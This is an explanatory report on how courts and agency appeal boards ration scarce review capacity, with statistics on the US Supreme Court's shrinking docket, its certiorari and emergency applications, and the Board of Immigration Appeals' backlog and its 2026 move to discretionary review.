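# Rationed review capacity in courts and oversight bodies

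## What does it mean to ration review?

Most official decisions never come before anyone with the power to change them. In 2013, judges inside the US Social Security Administration decided 629,337 disability claims, and claimants took 18,779 cases to federal court, or about 3 for every 100 decided. Similar judges in another agency hear Medicare payment disputes, and about 3 in 10,000 of those reached a court. Gelbach and Marcus (2018) gathered these figures in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* to ask what courts can usefully do about agencies that decide hundreds of thousands of cases. Appeal boards, legislatures and inspectors general (officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside a government body) also oversee far more decisions than they can examine.

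A few terms make the problem easier to state. A delegate is a person, body or AI system that decides on behalf of someone else. A Social Security judge is a delegate, since Congress gave the agency the power to award benefits and the judge exercises it. A reviewer is a court, board, official or legislature with power to examine a delegate's decision and change it, or to make someone else change it. Review capacity, C, is the number of decisions a reviewer can examine in a period at a given level of care. If delegates make V decisions in the same period and the reviewer works flat out, the review rate is

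r = C / V

If delegates make 50,000 decisions a year and a reviewer can examine 500 of them, the review rate is 1%. If the delegates start making 100,000 decisions a year and the reviewer's capacity stays the same, the rate falls to 0.5%, even though everyone is as hardworking and honest as before.

The phrase "at a given level of care" matters because capacity depends partly on the standards reviewers choose, as well as on hours and budgets. Coan (2012), in *Judicial Capacity and the Substance of Constitutional Law*, points out that the US Supreme Court could decide an almost unlimited number of cases a year by flipping coins. Judges won't do that because they are committed to written briefs, oral argument, deliberation and published reasons, and they want federal law to mean the same thing across the country. A reviewer who halves the time spent on each case doubles C and r, but may catch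 no more mistakes than before.

Economists use "rationing" for any practice that restricts consumption of a good when there is not enough to go round. The paper *Rationing Antiretroviral Therapy for HIV/AIDS in Africa* calls this a morally neutral concept, and this report uses it neutrally too. Here the scarce good is the reviewer's attention. Levy's *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource* (2013) measures it in judges' hours and shows how scarce it has become in the US federal courts of appeals, where annual filings per judgeship rose from 73 in 1950 to about 330 in 2011.

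### A chain of filters

Review works as a series of filters, so the share of decisions it changes is the product of the shares that pass each filter. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions in a year. The people affected appeal 5% of them (5,000), and the reviewer accepts 2% of those appeals (100) and reverses 60% of the accepted cases (60). The review rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, and review changes 0.06% of all decisions.

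Different people control each step. The losing party decides whether to appeal, often on a lawyer's advice. That choice is partly a sign of error, because losing parties tend to have some idea whether the decision-maker got it wrong, but it also depends on much that is unrelated to error. Gelbach and Marcus found that disability and immigration lawyers, who rely on modest fees from many clients, usually earn more from another agency hearing than from a federal appeal. In disability cases, only the claimant may go to court, so courts never review mistaken awards. For these reasons, a 60% reversal rate among accepted cases does not mean that 60% of all decisions are wrong.

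Suppose the agency's output doubles to 200,000 decisions while people appeal at the same rate and the reviewer can still take only 100 cases. Appeals rise to 10,000, the acceptance rate drops to 1% and the review rate drops to 0.05%, while the number of changed outcomes stays at 60.

Real chains are often longer than this one. A federal court that finds fault with a disability decision commonly sends the case back to the agency for another hearing. Gelbach and Marcus cite a 2007 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that 66% of claimants who win such an order eventually receive benefits, so about a third win in court and still don't receive them.

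### Four ways to ration

A reviewer short of capacity can refuse cases, make people wait, spend less time on each case, or limit who may complain and by when. Most reviewers combine several of these, and the mix depends heavily on whether the law lets them refuse cases.

In discretionary review, the reviewer may refuse a case without deciding whether the original decision was right. The US Supreme Court works mostly this way. A losing party petitions for certiorari, the Court's order agreeing to hear a case, and the Court turns down nearly all of these petitions. In mandatory review, the reviewer must hear anyone who properly asks. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that common-law countries typically give losing parties a right to a first appeal and often let their supreme courts choose which cases to hear, while civil-law countries usually extend the right of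 appeal to the highest court.

Shavell also worked out when a quick preliminary look, with the option of refusing a full appeal, is worth having. In the paper's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The look sorts cases into a promising group with a 90% chance of reversal and a poor group with a 10% chance. An appellant who starts with a 25% chance of reversal has an 18.75% chance of landing in the promising group, where a full appeal is worth 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000, or $125,000. The expected gain from looking first is therefore about $23,400, slightly more than the look costs. Sending the same case straight to a full appeal would lose $37,500 on average. On these figures, the preliminary look is worth its cost for cases that start with roughly a 23% to 69% chance of success. Below that range, society does best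 not to review the case at all, and above it, society does best to go straight to a full appeal.

The result assumes that the quick look sorts cases well. When it sorts badly, refusing review harms people with good cases, who never learn whether the decision against them was right. It also harms people outside the case, who go on living under an unsettled rule.

A reviewer who cannot refuse cases can let a backlog of filed but undecided cases grow. Levy imagines an appellate judge who faces 330 cases a year and decides to do 200 of them properly. The backlog then grows by 130 cases a year. Levy's extreme example is the High Court of Delhi, which in 2009 had a projected backlog of 466 years.

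Waiting also rations review because people give up. In fiscal 2015 a disability claim spent an average of 114 days at the initial decision, 113 at reconsideration, 480 before a hearing judge and 386 at the agency's internal Appeals Council. These averages add up to 1,093 days before a claimant who lost at every stage could take the case to court. The hearing stage has since become much faster, averaging 265 days, the lowest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. Delay is hardest on those least able to wait, such as people who are too ill to work and have no benefits, or immigrants in detention, who can end their confinement by dropping the appeal and accepting deportation.

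The federal courts of appeals ration review mainly by spending less time on each case. They hear oral argument in fewer cases, publish fewer opinions and let staff attorneys draft more of the decisions. Some critics argue that the judges have in effect given themselves the power to refuse cases, despite the statutory right of appeal. Levy defends the practice, with reservations, arguing that judges who have seen the same issue hundreds of times need less argument on it, and that a case already reviewed carefully elsewhere is less likely to contain a mistake. Levy adds that these are empirical claims that the courts could and should test.

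Courts that ration review do not cut back equally for everyone. In *Bottom-Rung Appeals*, McAlister (2023) hand-coded more than 11,000 federal appellate decisions from a six-month period. Decisions for people without a lawyer were about half as long as decisions for people with one, even after McAlister held constant the outcome, oral argument and whether the court published the decision. The gap is large, but length is only a rough measure of attention, since an appeal written without a lawyer may leave less to answer. It is an even rougher measure of accuracy, since a short decision can be correct. More than 5,000 reasoned decisions were also missing from the commercial database McAlister used, and 85% of those involved prisoners, criminal defendants, immigrants without secure status or other marginalized litigants. Later litigants with the same problems will therefore struggle to find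 out how earlier cases were decided.

The remaining method is to restrict which cases can be brought. In 2017 a Medicare dispute had to involve at least $160 to qualify for an agency hearing and at least $1,560 to go to court. Social Security lets a claimant whose health has worsened file a new claim, but only if the claimant abandons any pending appeal. Coan sees something similar in constitutional law, where the Supreme Court favours clear-cut rules that plainly shield most legislation from challenge, partly because vaguer standards would invite more lawsuits than the courts could handle.

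Limiting who may file excludes people with small claims, late claims or no idea that a deadline was running. It is also the hardest method to see from outside, because people who may not file appear in neither the backlog nor the refusals. An error that costs ten thousand patients $1,000 each adds up to $10 million, but under the 2017 threshold none of them could take that loss to court alone.

### What review is for

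How much this matters depends on what review is for. A 1978 study led by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, which Gelbach and Marcus take as their starting point, lists several functions, including public confidence and public information. Three purposes are most relevant to the problem of volume: correcting individual errors, settling rules for later cases, and influencing decision-makers who expect that someone may check their work.

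The losing party wants an error corrected, but supreme courts mostly settle rules. Shapiro (1980), in *Appeal*, argues that a court free to choose its cases behaves almost like a legislature, searching its docket for chances to make law, so the original trial becomes largely irrelevant. Shapiro also considers appeal from the viewpoint of a government's leaders, who depend on summaries that their subordinates write and can slant. An appeal lets leaders see one complete case, and low-level officials cannot know in advance which case it will be. That uncertainty gives officials a reason to handle every case carefully, though how strong a reason is open to dispute.

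A low review rate most directly limits error correction, because each correction uses one unit of capacity and helps one person. Suppose the invented agency's error rate, e, is 10%, so that 10,000 of its 100,000 decisions are wrong by the reviewer's own standard. The reviewer's 60 reversals, if all are right, fix 0.6% of those errors. Even a reviewer who picked only wrong decisions could fix just 100 of them, or 1%. In general, case-by-case review can correct at most r / e of the errors, which is a very small share when r is a tenth of a percent and the error rate is high enough to worry about.

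Gelbach and Marcus make the same point by comparing ways to spend money. In fiscal 2015 federal courts sent 8,646 disability cases back to the agency, about six and a half for each of its hearing judges, who were each deciding roughly 540 cases a year. The government paid $38.1 million that year towards winning claimants' legal costs, enough for the salaries of about 240 more hearing judges. If the lighter workload led each judge to make even seven fewer mistakes, the money would have done more good spent on those salaries. The comparison is hypothetical, and Gelbach and Marcus concede that claimants might behave differently, and have more trouble finding lawyers, if they could not go to court. But it is a serious argument against defending thin review as a way of fixing mistakes. They defend court review mainly because courts can notice a recurring fault in how an agency works and press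 the agency to repair it.

A low review rate can do much less harm to rule-setting. If 4,000 of the agency's 10,000 errors came from one misreading of a regulation, a single ruling could prevent the next 4,000, provided the delegates follow it, which they may not. Social Security tells its judges to disregard a federal appeals court ruling until the agency has decided that the ruling conflicts with its own policy and issued a formal notice. From 1990 until Gelbach and Marcus wrote, it had issued three such notices for the appeals court based in Chicago, which published at least ten opinions against the agency in 2015 alone. Many of those opinions may have changed no rule, so the gap doesn't show how often the agency defied the court. It does suggest that a ruling's effect on later cases depends on the cooperation of the body under review.

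### Ratios with different denominators

Review rates are usually hard to compare because they can use different denominators. In the invented example, the same 100 cases are 2% of appeals, which is the rate the reviewer reports, and 0.1% of decisions, which is the rate the critic complains about. The choice of denominator also changes real rates, even within one agency and one year. Gelbach and Marcus give three different counts of the work of Social Security's hearing judges in fiscal 2013, and each gives a different rate for the 18,779 court appeals that claimants filed.

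| Denominator | Number | Court appeals as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 793,580 | 2.4% |
| Disability claims decided | 629,337 | 3.0% |
| Decisions open to appeal | 458,869 | 4.1% |

These shares also compare different groups of claimants, because most of the court cases filed in 2013 concerned decisions from earlier years. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) avoids this problem by grouping disability claims by the year people filed them, but its figures for recent years keep changing as late decisions and appeals come in.

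Institutions count different units of work. The Supreme Court counts petitions, nearly all of them in cases that have already been through at least one other court. Inspectors general count complaints, which can range from a documented fraud to a clerk's rudeness. Congress, when it considers cancelling regulations, counts rules, and one rule can govern millions of transactions. A rate of 1% would therefore mean something different in each case. The ratios can be used to track whether a single body is keeping up with its own workload from year to year, but not to rank a court against an inspector general or a legislature.

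## Why does the US Supreme Court hear so few cases?

The US Supreme Court can refuse almost any case, and it decides far fewer than it used to. Heise, Wells and Chutkow (2020), in *Does Docket Size Matter?*, counted 215 decisions in the term that began in 1940. In the term that began in October 2024, the justices heard argument in 73 cases and decided 64 of them in 56 signed opinions, according to the Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). Today's justices have more clerks than their predecessors, as well as word processors and legal databases, so lack of time is at most part of the explanation. By the 1970s, Justice William O. Douglas was complaining that the Court was overstaffed and that the job took about four days a week.

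### From petition to decision

A party who loses in a federal court of appeals, or in a state's highest court on a question of federal law, normally has 90 days to petition for certiorari. Most petitioners who can afford it pay a filing fee and print their petition as a booklet. Those who can't afford it can file without the fee or the booklet. Most of these unpaid petitions come from prisoners and criminal defendants, who often have no lawyer.

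Law clerks, usually recent graduates who work for a justice for a year, read the petitions first. Petitions rose from 977 in 1940 to 3,794 in the 1972 Term, when several justices began pooling their clerks. One clerk now writes a memo on each petition for all the justices in the pool, so their offices don't each have to read the same papers. The Chief Justice then circulates a list of petitions that seem worth discussing, and any justice can add to it. The Court denies the rest without discussion.

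The justices vote on the listed petitions at a private conference, and four votes out of nine are enough to take a case. *The Judiciary Act of 1925* (Hardiman, 2026) points out that this "rule of four" is only a custom, not required by any statute or court rule. It lets a minority make the majority face a question it would rather avoid. The majority can still dismiss the case later on the ground that the Court should never have taken it, and the Court did this three times in the 2024 Term.

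Under the Court's Rule 10, the justices grant review only for compelling reasons. The rule's main examples are a conflict between lower courts on the same question and an important question of federal law that the Court has not settled. They also rarely take a case just because the lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule, so showing that a decision was mistaken is usually not enough. The petition stage resembles the quick preliminary look in Shavell's model, except that the justices sort mainly for importance, while Shavell's reviewer sorts for the chance of reversal.

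Disagreement between lower courts strongly influences which cases the Supreme Court takes. For example, several states have recently passed laws on posting the Ten Commandments in public school classrooms, despite a 1980 Supreme Court ruling against the practice, and lower courts disagree about these laws. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court faces another term jam-packed with controversy* (2026), that disagreement makes it almost certain that the justices will return to the subject.

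The Court can also choose which questions to answer within a case. In October 2026 it agreed to decide whether a federal statute lets the government deny bond hearings to immigrants who have lived in the country for years. It left out the question of whether denying those hearings is constitutional, and it passed over the case the government had recommended.

The Court usually denies a petition in one line, without giving reasons. The lower court's ruling stands, but the denial does not endorse it. The law professor Steve Vladeck writes in *98. Why is the Court's Docket Shrinking?* that a denial proves only that at least six justices did not think the case was worth taking. A justice who thinks the lower court was wrong may still vote to deny because the facts are tangled, because a better case is on its way, or because the other justices might make the law worse. The Court therefore turns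 away thousands of cases each year without ruling on whether the lower courts decided them correctly.

### How the Court gained the power to refuse

For much of its history the Court had to decide most of the appeals that reached it, so it rationed review by making people wait. By 1890 more than 1,800 cases were pending. Congress created the modern federal courts of appeals in 1891 to take over most of this work, but by the early 1920s the Court again had more than 500 unresolved cases, and it had to decide nearly three-quarters of them.

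Chief Justice William Howard Taft led the campaign to reduce the Court's delays. The Judiciary Act of 1925 let the Court choose its cases from the courts of appeals, apart from five narrow categories that it still had to hear. The Court could now refuse cases instead of delaying them. According to Hardiman, the number of pending cases fell by more than half within two years, and to 78 by 1937.

In 1988 Congress removed nearly all of the remaining mandatory appeals. The main exceptions are appeals from special three-judge trial courts, which hear disputes over matters such as how a state draws its congressional districts. Hardiman, a federal appeals judge, says, much as Shapiro does, that the Court now picks legal questions and uses cases to answer them.

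### The numbers for the 2024 Term

The Court received 3,856 filings in the 2024 Term, the latest for which the Chief Justice has published figures. Of these, 1,329 were paid and 2,527 came from people too poor to pay. In the 2006 Term, the modern peak, the Court received 8,857. The Dallas Express' *Path To Supreme Court Narrows As Petitions Drop 56% Since 2006* (2026) compared the Chief Justice's reports for the two terms and found that paid filings had fallen by about 23%, from 1,723, and unpaid filings by nearly 65%, from 7,132.

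A petition's odds depend heavily on which group it belongs to. The figures below come from the Harvard Law Review's *The Statistics* (2025), which counts petitions the Court considered during the term, including some carried over from the previous term.

| Petitions, 2024 Term | Considered | Granted full review | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 1,369 | 64 | 4.7% |
| Unpaid | 2,652 | 4 | 0.2% |
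| All | 4,021 | 68 | 1.7% |

A paid petition had about a 1 in 21 chance of being granted, and an unpaid petition about 1 in 660. A prisoner writing without a lawyer is likely to argue that the lower court got the case wrong, which is a weak reason for review under Rule 10, while an experienced lawyer knows to look for a conflict between courts. The gap in success rates therefore doesn't measure who had been wronged.

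The Court also disposed of 66 cases without a full hearing. It usually does this by cancelling the lower court's ruling and telling that court to reconsider the case, often in light of a decision the justices have just made. Counting those cases as grants would raise the overall rate to about 3.3%.

U.S. Courts' *Table B-2*, the federal judiciary's own count of petitions from the courts of appeals, lists 113 grants among 2,600 petitions closed in the year to September 2025, or 4.3%. The rate is probably this high because the table includes cases sent back without a full hearing. The table is also incomplete. It lists 171 new petitions and no closures for the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and has no row for the First Circuit, which covers most of New England.

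The share is much smaller when measured against the number of cases the lower courts decide. The federal courts of appeals decided 40,326 cases in 2023 and more than 47,000 in each of 2020 and 2021. Of the 58 cases the Supreme Court decided with full opinions in the 2024 Term, 55 came from those courts. If they decide about 40,000 cases a year, the Supreme Court reviews 0.14% of them, or roughly 1 in 730.

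The Court hears few cases in large part because most losing parties never petition it. Even if it had granted all 3,856 filings, including those from state courts, it would have reviewed fewer than 10% of the appeals courts' decisions.

### Did the cases dry up?

The number of decisions has fallen unevenly. Heise and colleagues put the average at about 177 a term in the 1940s, 124 in the 1950s and 167 in the 1980s. The number then dropped to 87 in the 2000 Term and 68 in the 2017 Term.

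Justice Neil Gorsuch told a conference of judges and lawyers in 2024 that petitions had fallen by roughly 40% in ten years, and that lawyers who wanted the Court to take more cases perhaps needed to file more petitions. Vladeck replied that most of the decline was in unpaid petitions, which the Court almost never grants. The number of paid petitions had barely changed, with 1,869 in the 2002 Term and 1,830 in the 2020 Term. But the share of paid petitions that the justices granted fell by about a third, from 5.5% in the 2012 Term to 3.8% in the 2020 Term. The number of decisions fell by a similar proportion.

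Newer figures give Gorsuch's account more support. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are Petitions for Certiorari Declining?* reports only 1,252 paid petitions in the 2022 Term, and the number has stayed below 1,400 since. The grant rate for paid petitions has recovered to 4.7%. Between the 2012 and 2024 Terms, grants of paid petitions fell from 83 to 64, or 23%. The number of paid petitions fell by about 9% and the grant rate by about 15%, so the justices' choices still account for more of the decline. But the 2012 rate was unusually high, and a comparison starting from a more typical term would attribute more of the decline to fewer petitions.

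Gorsuch's explanation, a shortage of petitions, cannot account for the longer-term decline in decisions. From 1940 until petitions peaked in 2006, their number increased about ninefold while decisions fell by more than half.

Paid petitions did start falling earlier than the total, however. *Are paid petitions for certiorari in decline — again?* (Migiel-Schwartz, 2023) quotes figures from David Stras, then a law professor: the Court received between 1,986 and 2,417 paid petitions a term in the 1980s and early 1990s, but only 1,693 in the 2004 Term. Stras argued on SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, that the Court had largely caused this decline itself. The number of cases it heard began to fall in 1986, and paid petitions began to fall in 1994. Clients who saw their chances shrinking plausibly became less willing to pay for a petition. If so, the drop in petitions is partly a result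 of the shrinking docket and not an independent cause of it.

The federal government, the Court's most successful petitioner, also began filing fewer petitions. The Solicitor General, who represents it at the Court, filed about 50 a term in the 1980s. The legal scholars Margaret and Richard Cordray found that this had fallen to about 15, as SCOTUSblog reported, while the Court's caseload fell from about 170 a term in the mid-1980s to about 80. Even if the Court would have granted all 35 of the petitions no longer filed, they would account for less than 40% of the drop in cases. The Cordrays call the causal relationship "murky", though they think the Solicitor General's restraint had a direct effect.

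### The 1988 law and the justices themselves

Two studies have tried to measure several causes at once. In *Explaining the Supreme Court's Shrinking Docket*, Owens and Simon (2012) used data from every term between 1940 and 2008 to estimate how the number of decisions per term changed with each factor when the others stayed the same. The factors included the 1988 law, the clerks' pool, the presence of Justice Byron White, and two measures of ideological distance. They associated the 1988 law with about 54 fewer decisions a term.

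Heise and colleagues repeated and extended the analysis. They collected data up to the 2017 Term, although their main regressions stop at 2015. They estimated a larger effect of about 71 fewer decisions a term, from 153.5 to 82.3.

Both estimates warrant caution. The 1988 law did not require the Court to hear fewer cases, since the justices could have filled every freed place with a case they chose. The decline had also begun two years before the law passed. A model like this represents the law only as a variable that is off before 1988 and on afterwards, so the estimate also includes the effect of any other lasting change from around that time that the model omits. Such changes could include the Solicitor General's retreat and the arrival of new justices.

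Stras studied five justices who joined the Court between 1986 and 1993. On average, they voted to grant review 46.2 fewer times a term than the justices they replaced, according to the ABA Journal's *After Five Justices Are Seated, Supreme Court Docket Falls ‘Off a Cliff’*. Justice White, who retired in 1993, thought the Court should resolve conflicts between lower courts and voted to hear such cases. Heise and colleagues estimate that White's presence added about 27 decisions a term, though the effect is not statistically significant in all of their models.

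These findings bear most directly on the Court's decision to hear a case, because granting a petition takes four votes. If several justices who often vote to grant retire within a few years, some petitions that would once have had four votes will get only two or three, and the Court will hear fewer cases even if nothing else changes. Stras's findings do not explain why the newer justices were more reluctant.

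Owens and Simon point to ideological division among the justices. They estimated that a Court whose justices broadly share an outlook would hear 42 more cases a term than a deeply divided one. In SCOTUSblog's *Legal scholarship highlight* (2012), a summary of their work, they explain that like-minded justices know what they want and can work towards it together, while justices on a divided Court distrust each other's aims and are warier of taking cases.

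Both studies measured division as the gap between the most liberal and most conservative justices, using scores estimated from the justices' votes. In the retest by Heise and colleagues, each one-point increase in the gap went with roughly 3% fewer decisions, and the result held up in most versions of the model. But the gap depends only on the two most extreme justices, so it can widen when one justice moves further out and the other eight don't change.

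The second measure, the ideological distance between the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals, did worse. Owens and Simon expected the justices to take more cases when they disagreed more with the courts below, because they would want to correct more rulings. But when Heise and colleagues reran the original analysis, greater distance was associated with fewer cases. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they added later terms, and it was significant in the predicted direction in only one of their alternative models.

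Relations with the elected branches may also matter. Lane (2022), in *A Separation-of-Powers Approach to the Supreme Court's Shrinking Caseload*, examined the 1951 to 2016 Terms, accounting for the preferences of Congress and the president. The Court agreed to hear fewer cases when the political environment constrained it. Lane concludes that when choosing cases, justices consider how the other branches will react. The effect was statistically significant but not necessarily large, and the political climate changed over the same decades as the Court's membership and jurisdiction.

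All three statistical studies are limited because they have only 65 to 80 observations, all from one court, and the biggest drop happened only once, within about a decade when several possible causes changed together. Their estimates also overlap, so it would be wrong to add the 71 cases attributed to the law to the 46 votes attributed to the new justices. The safest conclusion is that the decline came mostly from the justices' choices, after Congress had removed the cases they were obliged to hear. None of the leading explanations is that the Court ran out of time. It could probably decide twice as many cases with nine justices, as it did in the 1980s.

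### Conflicts left unresolved

Because the Supreme Court mainly exists to settle legal rules, the number of disagreements between lower courts that it leaves unresolved is a better test of whether it hears enough cases than its review rate of 0.14%. When two courts of appeals interpret a federal statute differently, the same law applies differently in different parts of the country until Congress or the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement.

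Kenneth Starr, a former federal judge and Solicitor General, drew on the Cordrays' work to estimate that there were about 400 such conflicts a year. If each of the 64 cases that the Court decided by signed opinion in the 2024 Term had settled a different conflict, the Court would have resolved 16% of a year's conflicts. This calculation is rough because Starr's figure is about two decades old, some of the 64 cases did not involve a conflict, and the number of conflicts depends on how serious a disagreement has to be to count. A stricter definition would produce fewer conflicts and a higher share resolved.

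Owens and Simon see several dangers in a small docket. Lower courts get less guidance, and the justices may lose touch with how the law is developing. The few cases the Court hears may also go increasingly to a small group of specialist lawyers and their corporate clients. Each controversial ruling also attracts more notice when the Court decides fewer cases, which could damage the Court's legitimacy.

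J. Harvie Wilkinson, a federal appeals judge, argued in 2010 that the Court's smaller docket was not a problem and would correct itself if it became one. Heise and colleagues add that when the Court leaves a constitutional question alone, elected officials have more room to settle it. That argument is a reasonable defence of restraint in constitutional cases, but it is much weaker for conflicts over the meaning of an ordinary federal statute, where Congress has passed one law for the whole country and courts are applying it differently in different places.

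### Emergency applications

While the Court has been hearing fewer argued cases, it has been handling more emergency applications. These ask the justices to block a lower court's order or halt a government policy while the lawsuit continues. The justices usually decide them quickly, with short written submissions and no oral argument.

Davis's *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* counts 136 applications that went to the full Court. The Court denied all 49 that concerned executions and all 32 from people who had tried a second justice after one turned them down. It put off six of the remaining 55 "substantive" applications for oral argument. Davis's case list shows that the Court granted 26 of the other 49, or 53%, although the accompanying summary gives 49%. The rate in the previous term was 23%.

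The Trump administration filed 27 of the 55 applications and won 19 of the 21 that had a clear outcome. It therefore accounts for much of the increase in grants, and a future administration with different filing habits could reverse that increase. The odds of success are still far higher than for certiorari, where even paid petitions succeed less than 5% of the time.

Vladeck's *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026) uses a slightly different method and finds 140 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications in the 2024 Term, with 31 grants, and 133 rulings in the 2025 Term, with 21 grants. About five years earlier, the full Court usually made around 70 such rulings a term, with 8 to 10 grants. Vladeck told NPR that the full Court now rules on twice as many emergency applications as argued cases.

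That comparison overstates the burden, because many emergency rulings are routine denials. But the 2024 Term had 55 substantive applications, nearly as many as its 56 signed opinions, and some took substantial work. Davis found that the justices wrote opinions on 31% of the substantive applications, and that dissents averaged 2,731 words. Half of the substantive rulings came within about three weeks of filing, so the justices cannot schedule this work around their argued cases.

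Some evidence suggests that emergency work competes with argued cases. By April 2026 the justices had caught up with the previous term's pace in argued cases, and Dallas (2026), in *A Supreme Court status report*, suggested that a lull in emergency rulings might be the reason. One lull is weak evidence, and emergency work cannot be the original cause of the shrinking docket, because argued cases had already fallen to 87 by the 2000 Term, while substantive applications were only 5% of the emergency docket as late as 2005. Emergency work may now be helping to keep the number of argued cases low.

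An emergency ruling also does less to settle the law. Lower-court judges, liberal and conservative, complain that the short explanations give them too little guidance, and some rulings come with no explanation. The justices have already ruled this way twice in one dispute over deporting migrants to countries where they have no ties. They sided with the government in June 2025 and again, without giving reasons, in September 2026. They have scheduled full argument in the same case for December 9, 2026.

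## What do agency appeal boards do when appeals outrun them?

Most appeal boards inside government agencies do not have the Supreme Court's freedom to turn cases away. They review decisions from systems of mass adjudication, in which hundreds of officials decide individual claims for benefits, payments or permission to stay in the country, often hundreds of thousands a year. A person who loses can usually appeal to the board. When appeals arrive faster than the board can decide them, the backlog grows until someone adds capacity, accepts less thorough decisions, or removes the duty to decide every appeal.

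The US Board of Immigration Appeals has been through all three. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether the government may deport someone. Either side can appeal to the Board, and the government generally can't deport the person while the appeal is pending. Only the immigrant can appeal the Board's decision to a federal court of appeals. The judges and the Board's members serve at the discretion of the Attorney General, who sets the Board's procedures by regulation. Congress has never legislated how the Board must hear appeals, so each administration has been able to rewrite the process.

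### From three members to one

The Board of Immigration Appeals received fewer than 3,000 new appeals and motions in 1984, more than 14,000 in 1994 and more than 28,000 in 1998. These figures come from *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim rule from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts and the Board. The Justice Department first responded by adding members, raising their number in steps from five to 23 starting in 1995. But three members still reviewed every appeal, however weak, and the backlog kept growing.

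A 1999 rule let a single Board member decide certain kinds of appeal by "affirmance without opinion". The standard two-sentence order upholds the result and makes the immigration judge's decision final. It means the Board considers any errors harmless but does not endorse the judge's reasoning. The immigrant never learns what the Board thought of the arguments. In fiscal 2001 the Board decided 31,789 cases, 15,372 of them under the new procedure, and its productivity rose by about half.

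Even so, 57,949 cases were pending in February 2002, two-thirds of them more than a year old. Attorney General John Ashcroft then sent every appeal to a single member first and reserved three-member panels for six kinds of case, such as those of national importance. The Board also had to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong. The 1999 rule had allowed a member to affirm without opinion, but the 2002 rule required it if the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issues were either settled by precedent or too slight to need a written opinion. Ashcroft cut the Board to 11 members at the same time.

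Ashcroft and Kobach (2009), in *A More Perfect System*, defend these changes, on which Kobach had advised. They reject the charge that the 2002 rule pushed members into unexplained decisions, because a member sitting alone could issue no other kind under the 1999 rule. The 2002 rule also let that member write a brief order changing the decision under appeal or sending it back. Both accounts are partly right. The 2002 rule did require unexplained affirmance in cases that met its test, but a member still had to judge whether an issue was too substantial for the case to meet that test. Ashcroft and Kobach accept that an increase in unexplained decisions was foreseeable.

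The Board completed an average of 4,314 cases a month in fiscal 2003, up from 2,649 in fiscal 2001. By January 2006 about 28,000 cases were pending, which Ashcroft and Kobach consider normal for a body receiving more than 40,000 appeals a year. Immigrants challenged the streamlining in eleven federal appeals courts and lost in all of them. One of those courts remarked that the Attorney General could abolish the Board, or let it choose its cases as the Supreme Court does.

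However, some of the work moved to the federal courts of appeals, where petitions to review Board decisions rose from under 2,000 in 2001 to more than 12,000 in 2005. The Board's extra output can't account for a sixfold rise, so immigrants who lost their appeals must have become much more likely to go to court.

### How the backlog came back

For years the Board's statistics obscured how long people were waiting. In 2012 the Justice Department's inspector general found that single-member appeals took an average of 372 days from start to finish, not the reported 54. The office had been counting from partway through the process.

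Pending appeals grew roughly sixfold in the decade after 2016, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Pending at end of period | Appeals filed | Appeals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34,226 | 30,227 | 33,241 |
| 2019 | 92,244 | 63,234 | 26,271 |
| 2022 | 118,103 | 38,901 | 31,763 |
| 2024 | 138,791 | 50,426 | 44,785 |
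| 2025 | 202,803 | 99,603 | 35,362 |
| 2026, first quarter | 219,945 | 28,359 | 11,171 |

In the last quarter shown, October to December 2025, the Board received five appeals for every two it completed. At that rate of completion, it would need almost five years to clear its pending cases even if nobody filed another appeal.

Fewer than 10% of immigration judges' decisions led to an appeal over roughly the two years before the interim rule, according to Newswav's *DOJ wants to turbocharge deportations*. TRAC, a research organisation that tracks the immigration courts, found that judges ordered 838,146 people to leave in the year to September 2026, in 84.4% of the cases they completed. That implies about 990,000 completed cases. A Board that completes 45,000 appeals a year would complete one appeal for every 22 of those cases.

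The Trump administration argues that more members would not help. The Justice Department expanded the Board to 28 positions in 2024, then cut it to 15 in April 2025. The Board completed 8,405 cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 with 28 members, and 11,473 in the fourth quarter with between 10 and 13 permanent members and six temporary ones. Output per member rose, but the first quarter was an unusually low starting point, since the Board had averaged about 11,200 cases a quarter in fiscal 2024. It completed 21% fewer cases in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. The figures suggest that headcount alone doesn't determine output, but they are weak evidence that a board short of capacity should have fewer members.

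### Dismissal by default

The interim rule of February 2026 made review on the merits discretionary, a step the appeals court had mentioned in passing two decades earlier. Each new appeal goes to one member, who decides whether to refer it to the whole Board for a vote. The Board must dismiss the appeal unless a majority of its permanent members votes to accept it within 10 days of filing, and it must issue the written order within 15 days of filing. After a dismissal, a federal court would review the immigration judge's decision.

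An appeal therefore needs eight votes if all 15 permanent seats are filled. A petition to the Supreme Court needs four votes out of nine. People who petition the Supreme Court have normally had at least one appeal decided on the merits already, while for most immigrants the Board is the first appeal.

The rule also cut the deadline for appealing from 30 days to 10, except for most asylum denials, where a statute protects the 30-day period. Asylum seekers whom the judge found ineligible to apply, for instance because they applied more than a year after arriving, get only 10 days. Appellants have to list all their arguments in the initial notice or lose them. The Board still decides bond appeals on the merits, because a detained immigrant can't take a bond decision to a court of appeals in the same way. The new procedure applies only to decisions made after the rule takes effect, so people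 with appeals already pending are still entitled to an answer.

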